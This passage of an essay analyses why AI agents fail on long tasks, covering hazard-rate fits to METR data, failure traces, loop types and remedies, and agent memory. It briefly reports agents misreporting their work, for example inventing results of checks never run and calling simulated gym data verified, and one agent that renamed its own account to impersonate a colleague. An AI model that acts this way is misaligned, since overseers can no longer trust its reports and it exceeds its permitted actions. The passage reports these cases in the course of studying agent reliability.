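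Telling a model to check its work was less effective. Some Gemma3 models improved at first, then filled their context windows with checking. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but this method suits an adding task unusually well because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. An agent halfway through debugging a program would lose its record of what it had already tried if it saw only recent turns.

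Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single reply. None of the large models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning, but with it GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, at a success rate of at least 80%. These results count against premise 5, the claim that scaling current methods will not supply agency, because bigger models completed more steps before failing, and a kind of training that labs were already scaling up removed self-conditioning, at least on this task.

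Adding numbers is very different from doing a job, however. If an agent has edited the wrong file, ignoring its earlier output does not undo the edit. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic tests, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough because it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such a run was a mistake.

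### The constant-hazard model

Real tasks do not come with an agreed number of steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures their length in METR's unit, the time a skilled person would need. His model has a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in the next minute's worth of human work, however much it has already done.

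The formula takes three lines to derive. Let S(t) be the chance that the agent has made no fatal error by point t in the task, and let c be the hazard rate. Over a very short stretch dt, the agent loses a share c × dt of whatever chance it still has, so dS/dt = −cS and S(t) = e^(−ct). At the 50% horizon, T50, this must equal one half, which makes c equal to ln 2 / T50. Substituting that back gives

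P = 0.5^(t/T50).

T50 is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do it twice.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

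METR's human testers did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their hazard were constant, their success rate would be 25% at three hours, about 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve. (Ord gives the prediction for twelve hours as 6.25%. He seems to have halved the chance at each doubling of length, but his own rule is to square it, so the discrepancy is larger than he stated.) He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but also that the result might arise because the human curve mixes people of different ability.

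### A hazard that falls as the task goes on

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change over the course of a task. The hazard at point t is proportional to t^(κ−1). If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. Below 1 it falls, so an agent that has survived the beginning becomes less and less likely to fail in each further hour. Adding up the hazard from the start to point t gives a quantity proportional to t^κ, and the chance of survival is e raised to minus that quantity. Making the chance one half at T50 fixes the remaining constant:

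P = exp(−ln 2 × (t/T50)^κ).

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the human testers. Between the first hour of a task and the tenth, the hazard halves at a κ of 0.7 and falls by about three-quarters at 0.37.

Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, roughly METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, attempts a 40-hour task, which is 3.33 times as long as its horizon. Under constant hazard, it succeeds with probability 0.5^3.33, or 10%. With κ at 0.7, the exponent becomes 3.33^0.7, or 2.32, and the probability rises to 0.5^2.32, or 20%. The table adds a shorter and a longer task.

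| Curve, with T50 = 12 hours | 1-hour task | 40-hour task | 120-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 94% | 10% | 0.1% |
| κ = 0.7 | 89% | 20% | 3% |
| κ = 0.37, the human value | 76% | 34% | 20% |

For a given horizon, an agent with a lower κ therefore succeeds more often on very long tasks but fails more often on short ones. An employer who wants an agent for one-hour jobs would prefer the first row.

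In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong. He changed his mind because κ, the extra parameter in the more general formula, was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because adding an adjustable parameter to a formula never makes its best fit worse.

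Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve were each the better fit for seven models. They nearly coincide where most of the data lie but diverge widely at very high reliability. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's implies, and the data don't show which is right. One of the original METR study's main authors estimates, in a January list of the study's limitations (METR, 2026), that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. METR's whole collection has about 230 tasks.

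### Comparing the 80% and 50% horizons

Each formula predicts the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. This ratio is 0.322^(1/κ), which is about 0.32 under constant hazard, 0.20 at a κ of 0.7 and 0.05 at the human value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. GPT-5's were 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. METR's corrected figures for Opus 4.6 are about 1 hour 10 minutes and 12 hours, a ratio of about 0.10.

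All three are below Ord's prediction, as expected under Hamilton's model. They also get smaller, and taken literally they correspond to a κ of roughly 0.83, then 0.67, then 0.49. This is only weak evidence that successive agents are becoming more like people, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. METR warns that better results on the hardest tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon.

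A few failures on easy tasks can have a similar effect, because METR's curve flattens when a capable model fails a trivial task. In a March analysis, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the agent's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon more than doubled, even though the agent's results on long tasks stayed the same.

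Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans also flattens the curve, because it mixes up longer and shorter tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A tentative correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% and raises its 80% horizon by 9%, which makes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon about 0.17. That is close to GPT-5's uncorrected ratio, so the apparent trend toward a human-like curve may be mostly an artefact.

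### Why this is not a record of one task

These curves are weak evidence about what happens during a run, because METR's time-horizon data record whether an agent passed each task but not when it went wrong. If agents succeed less often on ten-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, the reason might be that the longer tasks contain harder steps as well as more of them. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data.

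Averaging over unlike tasks can also make the hazard appear to fall when it is constant on every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 40 hours on the rest. Across the whole collection, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a little over 10 hours. A single half-life of that length would predict about 7% success on 40-hour tasks, but the actual figure is 25%, nearly all of it from the easier group. Someone who fitted a Weibull curve to the average would find a κ below 1 and might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

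There is some evidence for this mixture. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon. Random slips would have ruined only some of the attempts, so this suggests that GPT-5 lacked something those tasks required. Ord raised the possibility of mixed tasks in a footnote to his first paper. If tasks are mixed in this way, the hazard could still be constant within each task even though the average across tasks doesn't look constant.

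The human κ of 0.37 is especially hard to compare with the models' values because each model has its own curve, while the human curve pools people of different skill. Pooling lowers κ, for the same reason as with the two groups of tasks. People may well be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, but we can't conclude that from the human κ.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, concluded that failures compound nonlinearly with task length. This would be true under constant hazard, falling hazard or plain p^n, so the finding does not favour any of them.

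### Whether scale changes κ

Hamilton found that more capable models have a lower overall hazard, and so a longer horizon, but not a lower κ. He compares this to cancer in large animals. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. He saw no sign that larger models had acquired anything similar. If κ reflects an ability to recover from mistakes, and scale does not improve that ability, premise 5 would have some numerical support.

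Hamilton acknowledges that the evidence is thin. He estimated two numbers for each model from limited data, and errors in one tend to produce errors in the other. The weaker models mostly failed immediately, so there is little data on how their hazard would have changed later. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of zero on tasks of two to four hours came from only six tasks in METR's original collection, most of them cybersecurity contests. A handful of results like these can heavily affect the shape of a model's curve.

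Claude Opus 4.5 shows how uncertain the estimates of κ are. Its 50% horizon was excellent for its time but its 80% horizon was only average, so Ord was quite sure its κ would be closer to the human one. Hamilton's fit instead gave it about the same κ as other agents, which puzzled Ord, who thought noise might be the cause.

METR ran a test that bears on this point, though it wasn't designed to. It compared several curves by hiding a family of tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results. The best predictions came from a version of METR's curve in which every model has the same steepness. This could support Hamilton, since steepness plays much the same part in METR's curve as κ does in his. But the same result would appear if models did differ in steepness and the data were too noisy to reveal it. METR also attributes the result to noise, saying that estimating a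 separate slope for each model adds more noise than it is worth.

Agents could handle longer tasks even if κ never changed. At a κ of 0.7, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 200 hours to complete 80% of 40-hour tasks. Starting from 12 hours, that is a little over four doublings, and recent horizons have doubled roughly every four months. The trend may slow down, but a fixed κ is no reason to expect it to. Supporting premise 5 requires evidence that the hazard itself will stop falling, and in Hamilton's fits it has kept falling so far.

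### What went wrong in failed runs

Logs of failed runs give more direct evidence about timing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent was able to carry out each of these actions, but it never checked whether Alex had received the message.

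In their main study, Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions. The error that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was two-thirds of the run. In 42% of cases, the agents had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never performed.

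That the errors behind failures tended to occur early is weak evidence that the chance of error per step falls during a task. It fits that pattern, since a constant and fairly low chance would put the typical error near the middle of the planned work. But the method was to find the earliest error that contributed to the failure, which favours early answers. Runs also get longer when an agent flounders after its mistake, so the mistake appears earlier as a percentage of the run. A language model traced the errors, and no human checked its records, although its answers were within one step of existing human labels in 59% of the runs that had them.

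In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of these. In 41, no agent mentioned it, although at least one had it in its input. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. For instance, one agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

These proportions come only from failed runs. An agent that used the evidence and repaired its mistake would often have succeeded, and its run would then not have been in the sample. Agents therefore probably overlook a smaller share of the evidence across all their work. Agents were also only partly responsible for some of the failures. Wang and colleagues drew part of their sample from a collection of 58 runs, 26 of which ended after the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of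 those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

A broader study, *TRACE* by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, also finds much of the trouble in checking. It analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four tests and sorted the failures into three kinds: bad plans or actions, poor monitoring of what was happening, and wrong judgements of the outcome. The same patterns recurred across tests and model families, and the paper recommends training that gives feedback on individual steps. The models included GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5 but not the strongest of 2026, so the results show that the weakness is widespread but not how much of it remains in the best models.

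Noticing an error also doesn't ensure that an agent fixes it. In 34 of Wang and colleagues' runs, the agents responded in some way, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error, which is partly to be expected because the sample consisted of failed runs. In their new plans, the agents typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the same problem came back in another form. Returning the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough to fix the error in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have made the same mistake again.

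## Why agents get stuck in loops

An agent that overlooks evidence of its own mistakes often repeats actions that have already failed, which people call being stuck in a loop. Loops are a main sign of weak agency in the July 2025 argument. But the term covers at least four different problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Four kinds of loop

Text repetition happens within a single answer and doesn't require tools. A model asked to list suppliers, for example, might keep writing the same company name until it reaches its length limit. A common remedy is to lower the probability of words the model has already used.

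In an action loop, the agent repeats a tool call with the same inputs and gets the same result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for the next unvisited server, and the tool returned the one at row 3, column 0. The agent should then have marked that server as visited, but it ran the same search twice more and got the same answer each time, because nothing had changed. It marked the server only later in the run. Repeating a call can be sensible, as when an agent checks again whether a download has finished, so *DeLoop* counts a repeat as a loop only if the result is also identical.

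An agent can also be stuck while doing something new at every step. In narrative lock-in, it settles on a false account of its situation and keeps it despite new results. For example, the vending machine agent that wrote to the FBI took different actions, all based on the false belief that its business had collapsed, so software that looks for repeated calls would have missed the problem.

A harness loop is caused by a fault in the program around the model. Suppose a harness prompts the model again whenever its answer isn't in the required format. If the programmer set no limit on retries, a request the model can't satisfy will keep costing money until somebody notices. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches agents' code for paths that can repeat a costly operation without an effective limit. The tool flagged 74 possible faults in 6,549 software projects,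 and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

That is about 0.7% of the projects. The true share could be higher, because the review covered only faults the tool flagged, but a fault in the code may never cause trouble in practice. Either way, harness loops are weak evidence about a model's agency, because a programmer can usually end them by adding a limit, however capable the model is.

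### What happens before an action repeats

A popular explanation of action loops is that models tend to repeat what is already in their prompt. When an agent's action achieves nothing useful, the harness adds the action and its result to the prompt. Because the model learned to continue text, this example makes it more likely to take the same action again. In this account, the unhelpful result doesn't change the choice. The model also considers few alternatives, and reinforcement learning may have reduced their number further.

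Chen and colleagues found that deleting an action from the prompt made an agent more likely to repeat it, the opposite of what the first step of this explanation predicts. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that agents solve through many tool calls. At each of 300 points partway through its runs, they compared a history that included the latest call and its result with one that left them out. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included it and in 48.8% when it didn't.

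So a record of an action usually keeps the agent from repeating it. This fits Demski's view that summarising caused some of the Pokémon loops. In CodeGym, replacing older history with a summary raised the share of runs with a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%.

The protection weakens as the run goes on. Chen and colleagues took 150 points where an agent had looped and rebuilt the history as it stood just after the action first ran. The agent repeated the action in 4.9% of samples with that history, and in 16.5% when all the later history was included. They also tested 80 points where repeating a call was reasonable because it had returned different results before. The agent repeated the call about half the time in those cases, so it was making some use of the earlier results.

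Despite these experiments, the popular explanation could still hold for agents that have already repeated themselves several times. Sinha and colleagues' adding task showed that a history full of errors can cause more errors, and a history full of repeats could likewise cause more repeats. In CodeGym, with the full history available, loops made up 2.3% of the first five steps but 13.9% of steps 16 to 20, as we would expect if the explanation were right. However, agents that were already in trouble are overrepresented in runs that last this long, so the rise may have another cause.

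There is better evidence that an agent can choose wrongly even when the result is in its prompt. Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs even with the full history. Occasional mistakes could produce this rate. The runs averaged about twelve steps, and if an agent has a 3% chance of a needless repeat at each step, about 31% of twelve-step runs will contain at least one. Chen and colleagues also compared the repeated action with the one that later ended the loop. The model assigned a higher probability to the action that ended the loop at only 49.6% of the points, which is about the rate expected by chance.

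### Overconfidence before a loop

A stuck agent also tends to be very confident in its next action. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. *TIDE* (2026), which diagnoses agents from the logs of their runs, found much lower entropy on steps where agents were looping than on other steps, and it attributes most loops to overconfidence.

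It is hard to tell whether low entropy causes loops or results from them. After three identical calls, a fourth is easy to predict, so a loop would lower the entropy whatever had started it. *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* found that the actions of agents working through a command line often became more confident and predictable over a long period before a loop began. This makes it less likely that low entropy is only a product of the repetition, but it doesn't establish that confidence causes the loop. An agent that is carrying out the right solution should also become predictable, so an alarm based on entropy is useful only if it can distinguish that agent from one that is about to loop.

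### Too little exploration

An agent may repeat itself because it has not looked for anything else to do. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, using a grid where the agent learns what a cell contains only by visiting it. Some cells hold tasks, and some tasks can be completed only after others. To reach the goal, the agent has to find the tasks, remember where they are, and return to a task once its requirements are met. The tasks have random four-character names, so the agent can't guess their order from its training.

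Park and colleagues count moves that no sensible strategy would include. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination, meaning an unvisited cell or a task that is ready to complete. This rule alone would miss an agent that wanders back and forth between two unvisited cells, because every step brings it closer to one of them. They therefore keep a second score, which starts again at zero whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a task:

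S = c + e + n.

Here c is the number of independent circuits in the agent's path, e counts every use of a connection between two cells after the first two uses, and n counts every visit to a cell after the first two visits. When the agent has several useful destinations, a move that raises S is usually an error, even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. Suppose an agent already knows the cells around a junction. It steps up, comes back, steps down and comes back again. This is its third time at the junction and it has learned nothing, so n rises to 1. Going down a branch and returning once doesn't raise S, since a sensible explorer has to do that.

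An agent makes an exploration error when it wastes a move while it needs to find something new, and an exploitation error when it wastes a move while it should be using what it has found. Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for about 95% of the variation in success (R² = 0.947), compared with under 1% for exploitation errors. The first figure is high partly because the test hides the goal, so an agent that doesn't explore can't find it.

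When Park and colleagues changed one sentence in the prompt to tell GPT-4.1 to give priority to unvisited cells, it made fewer exploration errors and had its highest success rate of the four prompts they tried. At least in this case, the model could explore better than it did by default, so some of its failures did not come from a lack of ability.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) found a similar pattern when models searched for the highest point of a hidden landscape, with each query revealing one point. Models often settled on a minor peak early and spent most of their remaining queries near it. Simple programs that split their queries between exploring and using what they had found did better across all the tasks and query limits in the study. The paper's detailed example comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now rather old model.

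### How a false account survives

An agent that explores too little can also keep a mistaken belief, because it never gets the evidence that would correct it. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) ran 30 trials in which agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two other agents, one of which was better. The agents typically settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it. In many trials, they chose the worse partner and never switched.

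The study compared them with a simple rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives a bonus to options it has tried less often. In a standard version, an option's score is its average result so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds played and n is the number of times the rule has chosen that option. Suppose that after ten rounds one partner has succeeded in six of nine attempts and the other has failed its only attempt. The bonuses are about 0.72 and 2.15, which makes the scores 1.38 and 2.15. The rule therefore tries the second partner again, although its success rate is lower. An agent that compared only success rates would choose the first partner, and one unlucky failure could make it avoid a better partner for the rest of the run.

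This is a very simple form of narrative lock-in, since the agent needs only one false belief, that its chosen partner is better. The agent that wrote to the FBI had built a much longer story. The failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced suggest that agents often keep believing such stories after they change plans. But none of the studies of loops gives a rate for narrative lock-in comparable to those for repeated calls. Such a rate would be hard to produce, because someone has to judge what the agent believed.

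Loosening the definition of a repeated call would not solve this, because trying small variations is often what an agent should do. Chen and colleagues also counted near-repeats, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different inputs. In runs with the full history, near-repeats were more common on the tasks that Qwen3-8B solved than on those it failed.

### What reinforcement learning does to variety

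Reinforcement learning could make this worse. Suppose two plans would both work, and an agent happens to succeed with one first. Training makes the agent more likely to use that plan again, so it gets more reward from that plan and rarely tries the other. The agent gets better at the training tasks but has fewer alternatives when its usual plan fails.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured this narrowing. It put agents in text-based worlds without a task and recorded what share of the important places, objects and situations they discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average before reinforcement learning on tasks and 18.8% after. An agent trained to finish tasks quickly has little reason to explore, so this loss may not matter on familiar work. It is more of a problem when the agent must first find out what its environment contains.

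Reasoning before acting may add to the effect. Zhang and Zhang found that when agents wrote out their reasoning before each action during reinforcement learning, their actions became less varied and training settled too early on one way of behaving. They propose a training method that starts with acting before reasoning.

Measuring variety is not a complete safeguard either. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang, Gui and colleagues, describes models whose reasoning still looked varied during training, even though they were filling in templates regardless of the situation. Entropy stayed stable throughout, so monitoring for a drop in entropy would have missed the problem.

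Reinforcement learning can also reduce loops, depending on which behaviour it scores. When Chen and colleagues used it to penalise each looping action, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 15.0%. The studies of narrowing used fairly small models in simple worlds, so they show a possible cause of loops in commercial agents, but not how often it produces them.

### Which remedies restore progress

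Runs with loops fail more often than other runs. With summarised histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the rest. Hard tasks could explain some of that difference, since they make an agent more likely both to loop and to fail. Removing the loops is a better test of how much harm they do.

Chen and colleagues tried many remedies on the same 300 CodeGym tasks with Qwen3-8B. Unless otherwise noted in the table, a summary replaced the agent's older history once it passed about 4,000 tokens.

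| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Keep the full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| End the run when a detector finds the agent stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Remind the model that it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Raise the temperature to 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Add a list of past actions to the summary | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
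| Block repeated calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Train on the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Most of these rows come from a single run through the tasks, so differences of a few percentage points in tasks solved may be due to chance.

Detecting a loop is easy, but deciding what to do about it is harder. OpenHands, a widely used harness for programming agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. Ending the run at that point saves steps, but it also stops agents that would have recovered, as the one counting servers did. Restarting from an earlier point gives the agent another chance, but it doesn't help when the plan or the instructions were wrong, as they were in most of Wang, Wen and colleagues' failed runs.

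A higher temperature makes the model's choices more random. At zero, the normal setting in these tests, the model always picks the most likely option. At 1 it follows its own probabilities, and above 1 it evens them out. A small increase does little to stop an overconfident agent from repeating itself. If the whole action is treated as one choice and the model gives a repeated call a probability of 90%, the odds of repeating it are nine to one. At a temperature of 0.7 the odds become 9^(1/0.7), or about 23 to one, so the agent still repeats the call 96% of the time. At a temperature of 2 it still repeats the call 75% of the time, and it also makes many more random choices in the rest of its work.

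In the CodeGym test, the higher temperature came with more loops and more solved tasks. If the gain in solved tasks is real, some extra variety helped the agent even though it did not stop the repetition. *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* proposes raising the temperature only when falling entropy suggests a loop may be coming, so the temperature would stay the same for the rest of the run. It also proposes repairing the agent's state, which at least addresses the case where every likely next action is bad.

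Summaries are necessary when a history outgrows the context window, but they are a poor way to stop loops. In *TIDE*, four small models summarised their own progress in five environments, and their scores fell in 19 of the 20 model-environment combinations. Even a summary that explicitly listed past actions did not help Qwen3-8B in CodeGym.

Park and colleagues got much better results with a different kind of record. Their harness kept the full history and used fixed rules to add a summary of what the agent had already observed. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. The summary contained no new information, but it listed the cells the agent could still visit and the tasks it could now complete. An agent can learn only what to avoid from a list of past actions.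 This may be why this record restored progress and the earlier one did not, although the models and tasks also differed.

In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents move around a canvas and see only part of a handwritten digit at a time. They still went in circles with unstructured text notes, but they revisited fewer places with a grid map.

Blocking repeated calls gives the clearest evidence that a loop can be a symptom of the agent not knowing what else to do. When the agent proposed a call it had already made, a blocker returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call. Almost no repeats ran, but the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It also solved about as many tasks in about as many steps. Blocking is still worthwhile where a repeated call would be harmful, such as a second payment for the same order.

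### Training an agent on its own loops

DeLoop trains the model itself to avoid loops. Chen and colleagues searched the agent's runs for loops, and from each one they took the repeated call as a bad example and the first action that broke the loop as a good one. They then trained the model to prefer the good action given the history just before the repeat. This required no correct answers or judgments about whether a run had succeeded, and most of the pairs came from failed runs.

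After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already run in only 13.6% of tasks, and used less than a third as many steps. Training it to imitate only the good action in each pair was less effective, leaving loops in 37.7% of runs. In a separate test, training on randomly chosen pairs of actions slightly raised the loop rate.

However, the agent solved hardly any more tasks, because it had mostly learned to stop. At the points where it would have looped, it chose the recorded good action about as often as before, roughly one time in five, but the share of cases in which it declared the task finished rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. Stopping earlier still saved steps. On the tasks where the trained agent answered quickly, it was right as often as the untrained agent, which had taken nearly five times as many steps.

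Larger models gained more from the same training method. Qwen3-14B went from solving 45.1% of tasks to 52.3%, and Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%, recovering most of what they had lost when their history was summarised. Qwen3-32B also improved with its full history, from 46.3% to 51.3%, so the training did more than offset the effect of summaries. Plausibly, the larger models often had a better action available and the training stopped them from repeating an earlier one instead, while the 8-billion-weight model often had nothing better to try.

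The benefits carried over only partly to other tests. Training on a wider mix of tasks reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate on web research questions from 22.4% to 1.2%, with no change in accuracy. Reducing loops does little for an agent that cannot do the task. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, the loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks solved went from 7.0% to 5.8%.

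### Loops in larger and newer models

*TIDE* provides the widest comparison of models by size. It treats a run as a path through the states of a small world. An agent completes a cycle when it leaves a state and returns to it, and enters a loop when it immediately repeats the same cycle. The loop ratio is the share of all actions spent on these repeats. An agent that pushes against the same wall five times in a run of ten actions has a loop ratio of 40%, because the first push does not count.

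The table shows the ratio, in percent, for some of the 17 models. The worlds involve stacking blocks, crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, solving sudoku, doing household tasks and shopping online.

| Model | Blocks | Lake | Sudoku | Household | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.0 | 63.3 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.8 | 32.0 | 22.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 28.5 | 9.8 | 34.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
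| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 | 37.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Larger models usually loop less. The larger model had the lower ratio in 17 of 20 comparisons with a smaller model from the same family in the same world. These comparisons covered Qwen3 with and without reasoning, Llama and GLM. Qwen3 on the frozen lake was an exception. Reasoning reduced the smallest Qwen3 model's loops on the lake and in the shop but increased them in the other three worlds, even though it had removed self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' adding task.

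Model size gave less protection against looping when agents had to operate a screen. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model that can process images, spent 32.6% of its actions looping on Android phone tasks. On desktop tasks, clicks made up about half of the looping actions for most of the agents. *TIDE* suggests that these agents have trouble locating what they want to click, so they miss a button and try again. Being more willing to try something new won't help an agent that cannot see where the button is. The Pokémon agents had a similar problem with walls.

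Even the best models, whose ratios are near zero, sometimes request information they already have, though they seldom do so many times in one run. Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if it contains even one needless repeat. By that standard, model size made little difference when agents had their full history. The rate was 29.0% for Qwen3-8B, 33.3% for Qwen3-14B and 26.0% for Qwen3-32B, and it was still 21.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

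Summarising an agent's history makes loops more common in strong models too. On the 139 tasks where the harness summarised Gemini 3.1 Pro's history, the loop rate was 61.9%, compared with 33.1% on the same tasks with the full history. The harness began summarising at only 1,400 tokens so that short tasks would trigger it. An agent with a context window of hundreds of thousands of tokens would need summaries far less often, so the 61.9% figure is not an estimate of the loop rate in ordinary use.

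Park and colleagues tested frontier models of 2026, including GPT-5.4, in their grid worlds, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached a success rate of 100%. *MNIST-PRO* tested more recent models and found large differences between them. Claude Fable 5 uncovered about 77 to 82% of a digit's strokes and seldom revisited the same places. GPT-5.6 Terra had a revisit rate of 46.1% in one setting, even with a grid map. Some of those revisits may have been necessary to reach other parts of the canvas, but the contrast with Fable suggests that many were not.

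Premise 5 looks weak for action loops. Bigger models usually get trapped less, and DeLoop reduced repetition further with an established training method that needs no new way of learning. The premise seems more plausible for narrative lock-in, where nobody has measured a comparable decline. These loop studies didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and most of their tasks take an agent a few dozen steps at most, so they are little help in estimating how often the newest agents get stuck during several days of work.

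## Memory and learning during a task

In CodeGym, Qwen3-8B got into a loop in about twice as many runs when its harness replaced older history with a summary. Summaries can do this much damage because an agent keeps only text from its earlier work. A person who forgets the details of a morning's work usually keeps some skill from having done it.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on sequences of office work, uses a formula that separates the two places where an agent can store what it learns. Slightly simplified, it is

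(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e).

An agent can learn from new experience if some procedure turns that experience into changes to the model's weights or to what the harness saves outside them. In ordinary use the weights don't change, so the agent can learn only through what the harness saves. Even then, a saved note affects an action only if the harness copies it into the context window before the model chooses that action.

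Companies have practical reasons not to update a model's weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists the cost of training infrastructure, the risk that new training damages older abilities, and the need to repeat performance and safety checks after every update.

### One fact, before and after a summary

An agent might spend thirty steps testing a program that imports a company's sales records every night, and discover that the program corrupts records whenever it reads two files at once. The agent then limits the program to one file at a time. The error messages, the failed experiments and the agent's explanation are all in the context window. While they stay there, the agent can see why it should keep the limit.

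Later the history reaches the harness's threshold, and the harness replaces it with a summary. The summary includes the line "import works, file limit set to 1" but nothing about corrupted records. The agent's next job is to make the import faster. It opens the settings, finds a limit that looks like an oversight, and raises it to eight. The program corrupts records again, and the agent needs another thirty steps to rediscover the cause.

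Patel (2025), who hosts an interview podcast about AI, had this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It would often reverse an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

The agent in the example could have written the reason next to the setting if it had recognised in advance that the reason would matter, but often this becomes clear only when someone is about to undo the change. An agent that keeps the whole history doesn't have to guess what will matter until the context window fills up. The commenter who blamed missing memory in the July 2025 thread doubted that windows would keep growing as they had since 2019, because the memory chips they depend on are no longer improving exponentially.

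### The case for learning on the job

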